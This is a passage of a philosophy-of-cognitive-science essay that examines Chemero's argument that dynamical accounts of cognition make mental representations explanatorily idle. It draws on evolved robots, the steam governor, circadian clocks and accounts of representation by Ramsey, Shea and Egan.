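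Unit 5 is harder to describe in representational terms. It was supposed to receive signals from a touch sensor, but a software error made it produce random noise between 0 and 0.25. The evolved network uses this noise to feed the loops that turn the robot when it sees nothing bright. Unit 5 does not represent contact with a wall, and it is not obvious what else it might represent. The dynamical description includes it without difficulty. Cliff and Noble (1997), in *Knowledge-based vision and simple visual machines*, discuss the difficulty of identifying internal representations in evolved machine vision systems.

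### The argument in steps

One can set out Chemero's argument as follows:

1. The dynamical account of the robot and its surroundings is complete. It predicts everything about the robot's behaviour that anyone could predict.
2. The representational account derives from the dynamical one. One has to know what the nodes do before one can say what they represent.
3. The representational account predicts no behaviour that the dynamical account does not already predict.
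4. If an account derives from another and predicts nothing further, it adds nothing to our understanding of the system.
5. The representational account therefore adds nothing to our understanding of the robot.
6. The best explanations of cognition will be dynamical accounts of which all this is also true.
7. The best explanations of cognition therefore do not need representations.

Either premise 2 or premise 3 could be true without the other. For example, Robert Boyle found in the seventeenth century that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. A complete account of the gas's molecules would predict everything that his law does, so the law adds no predictions. But Boyle did not derive the law from such an account, which nobody had at the time.

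Conversely, a description derived from an incomplete dynamical account can predict things that the account does not. Suppose someone has a phase portrait for a robot and a stationary target, and infers from it that a certain signal represents a white object straight ahead. They might then guess that the robot would follow a moving white object, although the portrait does not cover moving targets. The guess would be correct for the robot that found the white target. But the rules for its network lead to the same prediction, so the example does not refute premise 3 if the dynamical account is the full one.

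Premise 2 is too strong as a claim about the order in which people think of things. Cliff and colleagues at first concluded that C2 and a similar robot, C1, recognised the centre of the arena by its brightness. This conclusion came before the phase portrait, and it is close to saying that a certain level of light represented the centre for the robots. It implied that they would fail if the walls were a different height, because the centre would not be equally bright. Both robots had evolved with walls 15 units high. When the team tried heights from 5 to 40, C1 got rapidly worse as the walls became lower than 15, but C2 did about equally well at every height, so the conclusion was wrong for C2.

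A weaker version of premise 2 is more plausible: people can guess what a state represents before they have the dynamical account, but they need to know something about the dynamics to check their guess. The team discovered their mistake by testing the robot and understood C2's success by analysing its state space.

### Why content adds no prediction to the full state

Premise 3 follows from a short proof. Let D be the full state of the robot and its surroundings, R a description of what some part of the robot represents, and B a later event, such as the robot's reaching the target within 25 seconds. Suppose that R is a function of D, so that situations with the same D always have the same R. If d is a state that can occur and r is the corresponding value of R, then

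P(B | D = d, R = r) = P(B | D = d).

The two sides are equal because "D = d and R = r" holds in the same cases as "D = d". D therefore screens off R from B.

Suppose the robot starts in state d 100 times and, because of noise, reaches the target 97 times. We then learn that in state d one of its signals represents the target as straight ahead. This was true at the start of all 100 runs, including the three failures, so it gives us no reason to change our estimate that the robot has a 97% chance of reaching the target from d.

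The proof assumes that content depends only on D, but many philosophers think it also depends on the surroundings or on history. D already includes the surroundings if it is the state of the whole system. If D covered only the robot's network, the result would fail. The network could be in the same state whether the bright thing ahead was the target or a reflection, so learning that it was misrepresenting a reflection as the target would change our prediction about where the robot would end up. Similarly, someone who knows only that the wax in the radiator valve is at 22 degrees can work out that the room is at 17 when told that the pin is indicating 5 degrees too many. A complete dynamical account of a brain would therefore make representational descriptions of it predictively redundant only if it also covered the relevant surroundings.

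History needs an extra step. Let H be the history of the system, and suppose that R depends on both D and H. If the law of change needs no record of the past, then P(B | D, H) = P(B | D). We can calculate the probability of B given D and R by averaging over all the histories h that the system might have had:

P(B | D = d, R = r) = Σₕ P(B | D = d, H = h) × P(H = h | D = d, R = r).

The first factor is P(B | D = d) for every history, and the second factors add up to 1, so the total is still P(B | D = d).

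A string of characters specifies each of the Sussex networks. Someone typing at random could happen to produce the string for the robot that found the white target. On Millikan's view, the states of the evolved network have functions and those of the accidental copy have none, so only the evolved network has representations. But if robots controlled by the two networks started in the same state in the same arena, they would be equally likely to reach the target.

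We can easily leave something out of D by mistake. In the Sussex networks, signals take time to travel between units, so a list of the units' present outputs omits the signals still in transit. The frame that carries the robot also takes about two seconds to reach full speed, so two robots could have the same position and network activity but different speeds. If D omitted these facts, knowing about the past would improve our predictions, and so might knowing about a content that depended on the past. The proof applies only if D includes the signals in transit and the robot's speed.

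The proof also covers only later behaviour. It does not apply to questions about the past, such as which task the team rewarded, or to "why" questions.

### The same proof applies to temperature

The proof works for any quantity R that is a function of the full state, whether or not R is about representation. Temperature is one such quantity. If we knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a pan of water and its surroundings, and could calculate what they would do next, being told that the water was at 99 °C would not help us predict when it would boil. The same is true of gas pressure and every other coarse-grained quantity. Yet few people would say that temperature adds nothing to our understanding of boiling water.

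The proof also applies to the phase portrait, Chemero's own example of a successful explanation. Cliff and colleagues summarised a network of 16 units by the robot's distance and angle, grouped many positions into one region, and drew only the most likely move from each region. Someone who knew the state of every unit and the layout of the arena would learn nothing more about the robot's behaviour by being told that it was heading for an attractor. If a description were idle because it predicted nothing beyond the full state, the phase portrait would be idle too.

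Someone who knew everything about the molecules would not need to be told the temperature or that the salt was hexed. When we know less, temperature can improve our predictions, but the hex still can't. Learning of the hex doesn't help even if all we know is that the sample is table salt, whereas if we know only that a pan of water is on a lit stove, learning whether the water is at 20 °C or 99 °C greatly changes what we predict.

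Representational descriptions are therefore like the hex only if they also fail to improve predictions for people who know less than the full state. By Salmon's criterion, R is relevant for such a person if learning it would change the probability of B.

Learning what the robot with the white target represents can change what we should expect it to do, so the representational description is not idle in the way that the hex is. Suppose we know that the robot is a metre from the target but not which way it is facing. If we then learn that it represents the target as straight ahead, we should expect it to arrive sooner.

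Chemero could reply that learning that patch 1 is bright would help us just as much. This fact is also coarse-grained, but it belongs to the dynamical account and does not mention what anything represents. The reply suggests a better version of premise 4, on which a representational description adds nothing if, for every useful way of grouping states it gives us, the dynamical account gives us one that is equally simple and predicts at least as well. The proof does not show that any system meets this condition, so we have to check each case.

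This check is necessary even if premise 2 is true. People could measure temperature with a thermometer long before they knew about molecules, so it saved them from having to calculate what the molecules would do. If we had to work out a network's dynamics to find out what it represents, a representational description could not save us that work, but it could save us work afterwards. The phase portrait also came from an analysis of the network, and once Cliff and colleagues had drawn it, they could see where the robot would go without simulating every unit again.

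Another Sussex robot shows how the check might go. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, describe a robot that approaches a white triangle and avoids a white rectangle of the same height and width. The robot goes straight ahead when one patch of its view is bright and another is dark, and the patches are placed so that this happens at the triangle's sloping edge. It would be natural to say that some state of the robot's network represents the triangle, but the description in terms of patches is just as short and probably predicts more accurately what the robot would do if it met some other white shape with a sloping edge. One could say instead that the state represents a sloping edge, but this correction comes from the analysis of the network.

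Here, the dynamical account provides an equally simple grouping that predicts at least as well, because the robot has only two patches that matter. In a larger system, a thousand different patterns of activity might all lead it to approach a triangle, and "it represents a triangle" might be the only short description of what they have in common.

Even the better version of premise 4 assumes that prediction is all that matters. Chemero himself saw this as a serious difficulty, because the idea of representation has helped researchers think of new experiments. He compared the dispute to the one over atoms that Ernst Mach lost to Ludwig Boltzmann.

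## Checking that the dynamical account is complete and that it explains

Chemero's first premise is that the dynamical account of the robot is complete. Before accepting the same premise about another system, one has to find out in which conditions its equations hold, because they can be accurate in some and badly wrong in others.

The radiator valve shows how this happens. With 5 degrees outdoors, its equations predict a room temperature of 21 degrees. With 30 degrees outdoors and everything else unchanged, they predict 26, although a real room would warm up to 30. The error comes from h(S − c), the term for heat from the radiator. Once the wax is above 25 degrees, this term is negative, as if the radiator were cooling the room, whereas a real valve stays shut. In a hard enough frost, the equations predict too warm a room, because they assume the valve can open further than it really can.

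Anyone who claims that a dynamical account is complete should list the behaviours, inputs, surroundings and disturbances it covers. The governor's equations cover an extra loom and a sudden change of speed, but not a linkage that has come loose. Each phase portrait for the simulated robot C2 covers one wall height. Cliff and colleagues could work out the portrait for another height because they knew the rules of the network. Someone who had drawn the first portrait just by watching the robot could not have done so.

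### Predicting and fitting

The source of the numbers in the equations also matters. An engineer can measure the length of the governor's arms without running the engine, so the prediction that they will settle at 48° at 7 rad/s could turn out to be wrong. Friction is harder to measure, so the engineer might choose the friction constant r to make the calculated swings die away as fast as the real ones. The equation then fits the decay of those swings rather than predicting it, but with the same r it still predicts what the arms will do after a different jump in speed.

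A model of infants' reaching has the same mixture. In Jean Piaget's A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy several times at place A, and the infant finds it there. The experimenter then hides it at B while the infant watches. Infants between 7 and 12 months old often still reach for A, and older ones reach for B. Esther Thelen and colleagues modelled this in 2001 by giving every location x a level of activation u, with a reach towards any location whose activation passes a threshold. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, discusses their equation, which one can write as

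τ du/dt = −u + S + (the effect of other locations)

The −u term makes activation fade, and τ sets how quickly. Other locations excite or inhibit this one to a degree that depends on a parameter g. The input S has three parts: the fixed layout of the task, the cue when the experimenter hides the toy, and a trace of earlier reaches.

Suppose the layout contributes 1 unit at both places, the memory trace adds 3 at A, and the cue adds 4 at B. While the cue lasts, B receives 5 units and A receives 4. After it fades, A still receives 4 and B only 1. The infant will reach for A unless the activation built up at B can sustain itself, which depends on g.

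The model behaves like the younger infants at one value of g and like the older infants at another. If the modellers choose these values to match the two ages, the model has not predicted that infants will improve at 12 months. It could still predict, without further changes to g, what the same infants will do after a shorter delay.

### Does an accurate equation explain?

Equations can pass these checks and still not explain why the system behaves as it does. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model is explanatory only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or properties of a mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables to causal relations between those parts. Without this mapping, the equations only redescribe the behaviour, however well they predict it.

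The governor's equations satisfy this requirement because θ and ω are properties of the arms and the engine, and each term corresponds to something that pushes, pulls or rubs. The equation for finger-wagging is a standard example of an equation that fails it, because its variable, the relative phase of the fingers, is part of the behaviour. Walmsley notes in *Please Explain* (2017) that its inventors built the equation to match the main features of the data and left the cause of the coupling to further research.

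On its own, Chemero's phase portrait would also fail to explain the robot's behaviour, because its arrows only summarise where the robot goes. But Cliff and colleagues derived the arrows from the network, so the portrait and the network together explain why C2 turns in one region and goes straight in another.

According to Craver, whom Zednik quotes, the mapping matters even when a model's predictions are already correct, because an explanation shows why the relations in the model hold, and therefore when they might fail. Someone who had tested the equation for the heated room all winter, but knew nothing else about the system, would have no reason to distrust it in July. If they also knew that h(S − c) describes hot water passing through a valve, they would see that the flow can't be negative. Knowing the mechanism is thus one of the best ways to check how complete an account is.

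Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, defend dynamical models that do not specify a system's parts. They argue that such models let people predict what would happen in conditions nobody has observed, and that these predictions can guide new experiments. The best of these models also bring apparently unrelated phenomena, such as limb movements and speech, under a few closely related equations. Some philosophers regard this kind of unification as the essence of explanation.

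The flagpole is a problem for part of this defence, because calculating a pole's height from its shadow also works for poles that nobody has measured. But the shadow calculation does not correctly predict the effects of interventions. If someone heaps up earth where the shadow falls, the shadow gets shorter and the pole does not. A good dynamical model does predict the effects of interventions, such as turning the knob on the valve or pushing a finger out of its rhythm. This makes it a much stronger candidate for an explanation than the shadow calculation, although one may still want to know why its law holds.

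Zednik replies to the mechanists differently, arguing that differential equations can describe a mechanism as easily as a law. He counts the model of infants' reaching as a sketch of a mechanism, because its three inputs are operations that combine to produce the reach, and Thelen and colleagues intended to look for the brain areas responsible. His other example is a simulated agent built by Randall Beer, in which the parts of the mechanism are the agent's embodied brain and its surroundings. The two constantly affect each other, but Beer could still describe what each contributes.

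If Zednik is right, we cannot dismiss dynamical explanation in general as mere description and have to look at each model. But his reply creates a problem for Chemero, because a model that identifies parts and operations also provides candidates for producers and consumers of representations. Zednik points out that other researchers have already looked for representations in both the reaching model and Beer's agent. The reaching model has a term for the memory of earlier reaches. That term has the same effect on the equation whether or not we say it stands for those reaches, so Chemero's question about what the label adds is still open. But a successful dynamical model does not necessarily do without representations.

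Other philosophers reject the mapping requirement itself. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) analyses a neuroscientific model that she thinks is explanatory even though it doesn't fit the mechanists' framework. She compares it with what the philosopher Robert Batterman calls minimal models, which explain why different systems behave alike by showing that most of their details make no difference. For example, a pendulum, a plucked ruler and a car on its springs all oscillate in much the same way when displaced slightly. Almost any restoring force is roughly proportional to the displacement near a resting position, so the materials hardly matter.

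In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf defends psychological models on similar grounds. We can break a child's ability to do division into simpler abilities, such as copying numbers and multiplying, and find independent evidence for each without assigning any of them to a part of the brain. Weiskopf thinks such a model can be accurate, well supported and explanatory. This view helps defenders of dynamical laws, but it helps their opponents equally, because a representational model would not need to map onto parts to explain either.

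### Circadian clocks

Most organisms have circadian clocks, which are internal clocks that keep their activities to a cycle of about 24 hours, even in constant darkness. Bechtel offered research on these clocks as a model for cognitive science because it describes a mechanism and also, in his view, a representation of the time of day. Stepp, Chemero and colleagues replied that a dynamical account needs neither a mechanism nor a representation.

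*Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* (Bechtel, 2011) describes a mechanism that Paul Hardin and colleagues proposed for fruit flies in 1990. Cells copy a gene called *per* into messenger RNA, from which they make a protein, PER. PER enters the nucleus and inhibits this copying, so the cell makes less PER. As the existing PER breaks down, the inhibition weakens and the cycle begins again. PER levels peak about eight hours after RNA levels. Such a loop could settle at a steady level, so researchers needed a set of differential equations to show that, with plausible values, it would keep oscillating. The actual mechanism turned out to involve several more genes.

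In mammals, the central clock is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small brain structure that receives signals from the retina. Bechtel thinks it represents the time of day because daylight keeps its oscillations in step with the sun, and the rest of the body uses them to time its activities. Many bodily rhythms are not synchronized with anything outside the body, and he sees no reason to treat those as representations.

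The evidence for use comes from surgical experiments. Rats lose their daily rhythm of movement when researchers destroy this nucleus, and a transplant can restore that rhythm but not the hormonal rhythms. If the donor is a mutant with an unusually short or long cycle, the recipient's behaviour follows that cycle.

Stepp and colleagues concentrate on the fact that organisms prepare for dawn before it comes, which seems to require a prediction and therefore something that represents the future. Their alternative is a pair of equations:

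dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y_τ)

Here x is the light-dark cycle and y is the organism's rhythm. The function g (unrelated to the g in the reaching model) describes how y would change by itself, k is the coupling strength, and y_τ is the value of y a time τ earlier.

How y can run ahead of x is easiest to see when f and g are the same. Suppose τ is two hours and y is already two hours ahead, so that y now has the value x will have in two hours. Two hours ago, y had the value x has now, so the difference x − y_τ is zero. y then changes by the same law as x and stays two hours ahead. If y slips from this lead, the difference is no longer zero, and with suitable values of k and τ it restores the lead. The organism's rhythm therefore anticipates the light without calculating anything about the future.

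In Stepp and colleagues' simulations, the driven system runs ahead even though f and g differ. The simulations also reproduce gradual adjustment to a new time zone and the way bodily rhythms drift apart when an organism is isolated from daylight.

Experiments on plants, bacteria and pigeons have shown that rhythms often fade completely in isolation. Stepp and colleagues challenge believers in representation to explain why a representation of the time should deteriorate, and why it does so suddenly in some cases and slowly in others. In their own simulation, the rhythm faded when the driver was switched off, and k determined whether it faded abruptly or gradually.

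This is a fit, not a prediction, because they chose the values of k to show that both patterns are possible. The equations contain no quantity that anyone has measured in a pigeon. In the terms Weiskopf takes from Craver, this is a *how-possibly* model. It shows that anticipation does not require an explicit forecast, but it is far from a complete account of a particular organism's clock.

The mechanists can explain at least one kind of fading in more detail. Researchers once thought that the clocks in organs such as the liver died out without signals from the brain. Bechtel reports that a team later tracked liver and lung tissue in culture and found rhythms that lasted at least 20 cycles. The individual cells had kept oscillating but drifted out of step, so the total signal flattened. Even in the central clock, the periods of isolated cells range from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. Two cells with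 periods of 23 and 25 hours that start together will be half a cycle apart after six days, so their peaks and troughs will cancel out.

That explanation might not work for every plant or pigeon, but it depends on identifying the parts. It includes nothing about what the cells represent. On this point, Bechtel's mechanism does better than the generic equations, and his representational description adds nothing.

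Stepp and colleagues also have not ruled out that the clock is a representation. They point out that the driven system contains no model of the driver, but Chemero's own definition does not require one. If y evolved to keep an animal's activities in step with the day, and the animal's organs use it for that purpose, it meets all three of his conditions. The equations do support his more modest claim that one can describe how a clock might anticipate the dawn without mentioning representation.

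### Things that are absent or abstract

The governor, the Sussex robots and a light-driven clock all respond to something that regularly affects them. In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that such examples are too easy. They called a task "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or abstract. Shopping today for tomorrow's coffee concerns something absent, because the coffee sends out no signal that could guide the shopper. Picking out the pope's belongings concerns something abstract in Clark and Toribio's sense, because a ring, a robe and a staff look different and share no signal that marks them as the pope's.

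Macaques provide a less fanciful example. A high-ranking female's support often decides a fight, and she tends to support monkeys that groom her. Other macaques avoid fighting monkeys they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. Clark and Toribio thought that a good explanation would, at first sight, have to include inner stand-ins for the social hierarchy and for past grooming. They claimed only that nobody had yet explained this kind of behaviour without representations, not that doing so was impossible.

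Facchin argues in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that this objection rests on a false assumption, because an agent's surroundings may supply the information it needs about something absent. A visitor who lands at Malpensa airport, some 60 km from Milan, can't see the city's cathedral and has no mental map of the route, but can get there by following signs and asking people. Similarly, some wasps leave a chemical mark where they have already searched, so they don't have to remember it. Facchin also suggests that macaques could rely on visible signs of dominance, and on associations they form because allied monkeys stay close together.

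This weakens the objection but doesn't provide a dynamical account of the tasks. The visitor still has to read the signs and choose the metro sign over the one for the toilets. Facchin says that explaining how people do this is a separate job, and does not claim that their heads contain no representations.

If the law of change does not depend on past states, a past event can affect present behaviour only through the present state of the whole system. So when a macaque that saw the grooming behaves differently from one that did not, something must differ now, either in the monkeys or around them. With the wasp, the difference is a chemical on the ground. If the groomer and the female are far apart and nothing else around the macaques differs, the difference must be inside the macaque, possibly as an association. Whether such a trace counts as a stand-in depends on how "stand-in" is defined.

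Facchin's second argument is that, by representationalists' own standards, dynamicists have already met the challenge. Representationalists hold that vision is ambiguous, since a ball casts the same image on the retina as one twice as wide and twice as far away, and that signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to guide the movement. Perceived objects would then count as abstract and one's own body as absent, so any robot that sees and moves would already perform representation-hungry tasks. But this assumes that the robots face the same difficulties as animals. The robot in the dark arena only had to find a bright patch, and some related robots could not tell the target from a reflection.

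### What researchers have actually modelled

Some of the examples are working machines, such as robots with no memory store that learn to find their way through T-shaped mazes. According to Facchin, these robots keep the information they need in their position relative to the walls. A robot that had drifted towards the left-hand wall might need no other record of which way to turn. Barbara Webb's robot cricket finds a singing male because its hearing responds to little else. A simple network with no layer between its input and output can also distinguish mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. The network is evidence that an abstract target does not always require an inner stand-in, but it goes from echo to answer in one step, so an account of how it works is hardly a dynamical explanation.

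A 2002 study of imagined action by Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager offers one of the few dynamical accounts with equations of human thought about absent things. People judged whether they could reach a distant object with a rod, without trying to reach it. The model treats their judgements as movements between attractors, and Zednik lists it among the work that used the finger equation as a template. Kaplan and Craver's objection applies to the model because its variables describe the judgements, not parts of the brain.

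Other cases are representation-free only in principle. Facchin cites philosophical accounts of pretending and arithmetic, but these don't provide equations for calculating what a child will pretend next or which sum an adult will get wrong. The same is true of the macaques and the visitor to Milan.

### When the account covers only a narrow range

If the equations hold only under certain conditions, the proof that content adds no prediction to the full state is limited to those conditions too. The limited proof still supports Chemero's argument about the governor and C2. But his sixth premise, that the best explanations of cognition will all be like this, becomes a forecast. Success with systems that stay in contact with their targets is weak evidence for that forecast, because the dispute is about systems that do not.

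Outside its range, a dynamical account can be wrong where a representational description is right. On the summer day, the equations put the room at 26 degrees. Someone who knew only that the valve closes when the pin indicates a warm enough room would expect no heat from the radiator and correctly predict 30. But someone who knew only that the wax pushes the pin and the pin shuts the valve would predict the same, without knowing what the pin indicates. So when the equations are incomplete, the representational description should be compared with the best other description available. For the macaque, nobody has the equations or a comparable description of its parts, so people who want to predict which fights it will avoid have to start from what it remembers about who grooms whom.

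## Fixing what counts as a representation and what its content explains

The claim that a macaque remembers who grooms whom means that some state of the macaque stands for the grooming. How strong this claim is depends on what a state must do to stand for something. Researchers need to settle that before they examine the macaque, because afterwards they can choose a standard they already know it will pass or fail.

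Cliff and Noble asked in 1997 how we would recognise internal representations if evolution did produce a design that used them. *Representationalism versus anti-representationalism* (Haselager, de Groot and van Rappard, 2003) concluded that cognitive science had no empirical test that could answer this, and that disputes over whether a given system has representations were therefore mostly for show. In a discussion published by Middlebrooks (2025), the philosopher Luis Favela says that researchers in the neurosciences and cognitive sciences still seem to use the word "representation" in very different ways.

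### When almost anything represents

One simple test for representation is to look for an isomorphism, a mapping that matches the relations among a system's states to the relations among some states of the world. Haselager and colleagues, who use the steam governor as their practical case, find that this test rules out very little.

Suppose an engine runs at 7.0, 6.3, 7.0 and 8.0 rad/s at four readings a minute apart, while a stone on a nearby windowsill cools from 40 degrees to 39, 38 and 37. If 40 and 38 degrees stand for 7.0 rad/s, 39 for 6.3 and 37 for 8.0, the stone's temperature gives the engine's speed correctly at every reading.

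In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam used the same method to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A physical system that never returns to exactly the same state is in a new state at each moment, so we can always label its states in a way that follows the automaton's rules. John Searle argued similarly that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall behind him had the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor. Putnam and Searle were attacking the idea that computation is enough for a mind, but their reasoning also implies that if a mapping is enough for representation, the stone represents the engine's speed.

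Choosing the stone's labels required already knowing the speeds. A minute later the stone will be at 36 degrees, which has no label, so the mapping predicts nothing about the engine. If someone had connected another loom at the start, the stone would have cooled in the same way and we would have labelled it differently. The claim that the stone represents the speed could not have turned out wrong, so it adds no predictive content.

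The governor is different because its mapping comes from the length of the arms and the strength of gravity. We can calculate in advance that an arm angle of 48° goes with a steady 7 rad/s, and the same rule covers speeds at which the engine has not yet run. A mapping should therefore be fixed in advance and hold in cases other than those used to choose it. This matters even more for trained networks, where a flexible enough mapping can match almost any activity to almost anything.

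This precaution excludes the stone but still admits every state that reliably covaries with something. The philosopher William Ramsey calls this the *receptor* notion of representation, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* reports that Ramsey thinks researchers rely on this notion when they find representations in the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex, in the frog's fly detectors and even in the Venus flytrap. Such claims can be false, since the flytrap might have turned out to close at random, but only by being wrong about what causes the state. Once we know that touching the hairs makes the trap close, we learn nothing more by hearing that the hairs represent an insect.

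The debate is not entirely about words, even though people disagree about the standard. *Much ado about nothing* argues that people can have a substantive dispute about mental representation if they first stipulate what they mean by it. It then offers a non-representational hypothesis as a rival to the representational hypothesis defined in this way.

### Doing the job of a representation

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, argues that anyone who posits a representation must explain how it serves as one in a physical system, which he calls the *job description challenge*. The first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, illustrates this with a theory that posits a pump in some bodily process. If the theorists say only that the pump absorbs a chemical, and not that it moves the chemical from one place to another, they have described a sponge rather than a pump.

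A compass easily counts as a representation, because a hiker uses the needle to find north. Someone could fully understand why the needle points north without knowing that people navigate by it, so explaining where a state's content comes from is not the same as explaining how the state works as a representation. Nobody reads the states of a brain the way a hiker reads a compass, so the theorist has to explain in physical terms how what a state stands for is relevant to what it does.

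Ramsey thinks receptors fail this test because they only pass on an effect, as a rifle's firing pin passes on the pull of the trigger to the cartridge. Saying that the pin represents the finger's movement to the cartridge only redescribes this chain of causes. By the same reasoning, the arms of Watt's governor look like a relay between the engine and the valve.

For Ramsey, the states that qualify as representations are parts of an inner map or model. His example is a car that drives itself along an S-shaped track. The car contains a groove of the same shape, and a rudder slides along the groove as the car moves forward. The rudder turns the steering wheel, so the car follows the track without sensing it.

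Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, uses the car to develop four conditions for a representational mechanism. The first is that the vehicle, here the groove, resembles what it represents in structure. The second is that the vehicle guides action through a consumer, here the steering wheel, that needs this resemblance to succeed. Structural resemblances are everywhere, but few matter to how a mechanism works. This one does, because reshaping either the groove or the track can change whether the car gets through.

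A key also has to match its lock, but nobody thinks it represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds that a representation must be able to guide action while it is out of causal contact with what it represents. The groove meets this condition in a weak sense, since the car touches the track but the groove and steering wheel do not. A car that tried out different grooves on a miniature track before setting off would meet it in a strong sense.

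The last condition is that the mechanism can detect its own errors. A car might have sensors on its sides that count bumps, and might stop and choose another groove after a certain number. Failing to get round the track would be enough evidence that the groove did not match it, so the car would not have to compare the two directly.

These conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient, not a definition, so Gładziejewski allows that a state that fails one of them could still represent in some other way. Lee and Calder (2023) leave the same possibility open in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*. Their main example of a system that meets all four conditions is a rat's *cognitive map*, located mainly in the hippocampus. Certain cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and the connections between these cells correspond to the distances between those places.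 The rat can use the map to plan a route before setting off, and the map changes when relying on it causes the rat to make a mistake.

The governor fails the condition about causal contact, because the engine turns the spindle that raises the arms. It also cannot detect errors. The Sussex robot that found the white target fails the causal-contact condition too, because it could head for the target only while the target was in view. Both systems satisfy Chemero's definition but fail the stricter test. Even if representational talk is useless for such systems, it may still be useful for rats that pass the test.

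The stricter test also makes the claim easier to refute. Someone who says that a rat has a map in this sense must expect signs of route planning before the rat moves and changes in the map after a wrong turn. Researchers can check both without having equations for the rat's brain.

Gładziejewski also rejects Chemero's separation of whether representations exist from whether the best explanations mention them. On the mechanistic view, an explanation has to describe whatever produces the behaviour. If the car gets round because its groove matches the track, an explanation that omits the match is incomplete. That seems right, but the explanation may need to mention only the match. We still have to find out what it adds to say that the groove represents the track, correctly or incorrectly.

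### One movement with two outcomes

Suppose someone puts the car on a mirror image of the correct track. The groove first steers the car left by 10 cm for every metre it travels, while the track drifts right at the same rate. With a metre of clearance on each side, the car hits the wall after five metres. The same turn of the wheels would have kept it in the middle of the original track.

Equations for the car and the track predict both outcomes, including where the car hits the wall, but they do not classify one as a success and the other as a failure. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, thinks that content's explanatory role is to explain this difference. Correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation explains why it fails. The car got round the first track because its groove represented the bends correctly, and it crashed on the second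 because the groove misrepresented them.

The explanation also distinguishes an error from a breakdown. If the car had crashed because the steering linkage was broken, changing the groove would not have helped, and the car would presumably have crashed on the original track too. In a reply to critics, Shea similarly suggests that patients with delusions may struggle in life partly because they radically misrepresent the world, whereas the effects of a brain lesion may have to do with the representational vehicles rather than their contents.

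Shea accepts that a causal account that leaves out content is always available in principle. His example is Moniac, a computer that models the British economy with water in tanks. The water levels stand for things like national income and tax, but they affect one another only through the physics of water and pipes. In the same way, one can divide an animal's behaviour into the effects of the surroundings on its senses, the effects of one inner state on another, and the effects of its movements on the surroundings.

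Content can explain success only if something determines what counts as success. Otherwise we could say that a river succeeds when it reaches the sea. Shea requires a *task function*, an outcome that the system produces in response to a range of inputs and conditions. Either someone must also have designed the system to produce that outcome, or natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival must have stabilised it. A river may reach the sea from many starting points, but it does not meet the second requirement.

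Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, so they swim towards water without oxygen, where they thrive. Natural selection explains why they have the magnets, but the process is a single causal chain from field to alignment to movement. Even dead bacteria turn to line up with the field. Shea thinks neither the bacteria nor the rifle contains a representation, because a representational explanation would match the chain of causes step for step.

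A monkey that has learned to choose the fuller of two buckets is a better candidate. Activity in part of its brain rises with the number of objects, whether the monkey sees them in various arrangements or hears them. The monkey can also reach for the bucket in many ways. An account that mapped each pattern of light or sound to a pattern of muscle movement would treat all these as separate cases. "It chose the left bucket because it represented more objects there" covers all of them. Shea calls this *bridging*. Ward (2026) similarly proposes that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different sorts of behaviour.

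The governor keeps the engine near one speed under many different loads, but the speed always affects the arms through the spindle, and the arms always affect the engine through the same valve. Saying "the angle of the arms represents the speed" therefore groups together no cases that "the spindle raises the arms" leaves separate.

Contents can also help to predict which mistakes will occur together. Shea describes a system that first represents the colour and movement of small patches of a surface, then combines them to work out how the whole surface is moving. A mistake about the colour of a patch is likely to cause a mistake about the movement of the surface. If signals only travel forwards, a mistake at the last stage will not affect the colour representations. A wiring diagram is enough to show which stages a fault can affect, but predicting the sort of mistake also requires knowing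 how the states relate to colours and surfaces.

### Have purposes gone the way they went in physics?

Chemero grants that representational descriptions answer a "why" question. They can explain, for example, that the Sussex robot turns when it sees nothing bright because it is looking for the target. But he replies that Newton's laws made purposes unnecessary in physics. Aristotle had explained a stone's fall by its tendency to move to its natural place. Once physicists could calculate the fall from forces, they no longer had to ask what the stone was falling for, and physics was no worse off. A complete dynamical account might make the purposes of robots and animals unnecessary in the same way.

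One difference is that the network in the Sussex robot can go wrong in a way that a falling stone cannot. Nothing has gone wrong with a stone that lands on a shelf, and no stone exists because earlier stones reached the ground. The network exists because its ancestors brought their robots close to a target, so an explanation of its particular wiring has to mention what those ancestors achieved. The equations for the finished robot take the wiring as given and don't explain it.

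A defender of Chemero could extend the equations to cover how the networks were bred, including the scoring, copying and random mutations. Purposes would then not be an extra force acting on the robot, so the analogy holds in that respect. But the extended account would still have to describe the scoring, which favoured networks for how close they brought the robot to the target, regardless of their wiring.

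Physiology is a closer comparison than the physics of falling stones. A heart valve's function is to stop blood flowing backwards, so physiologists say that a leaking valve is failing. Newton's laws account for the blood's motion, but that gives physiologists no reason to stop describing the valve this way.

This accounts for success and failure but not yet for content. A leaking heart valve fails without misrepresenting anything. Perhaps a function and a mismatch are also enough to explain the car's failure, since the groove is supposed to fit the track and doesn't. Egan holds a view of this kind.

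### Egan's alternative

The philosopher Frances Egan set out her position in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and developed it into a book, *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). She reduces it to three claims in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. The first is that calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. The second is that content is not essential to the state, because the same kind of state could have had different content or none. The third is that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

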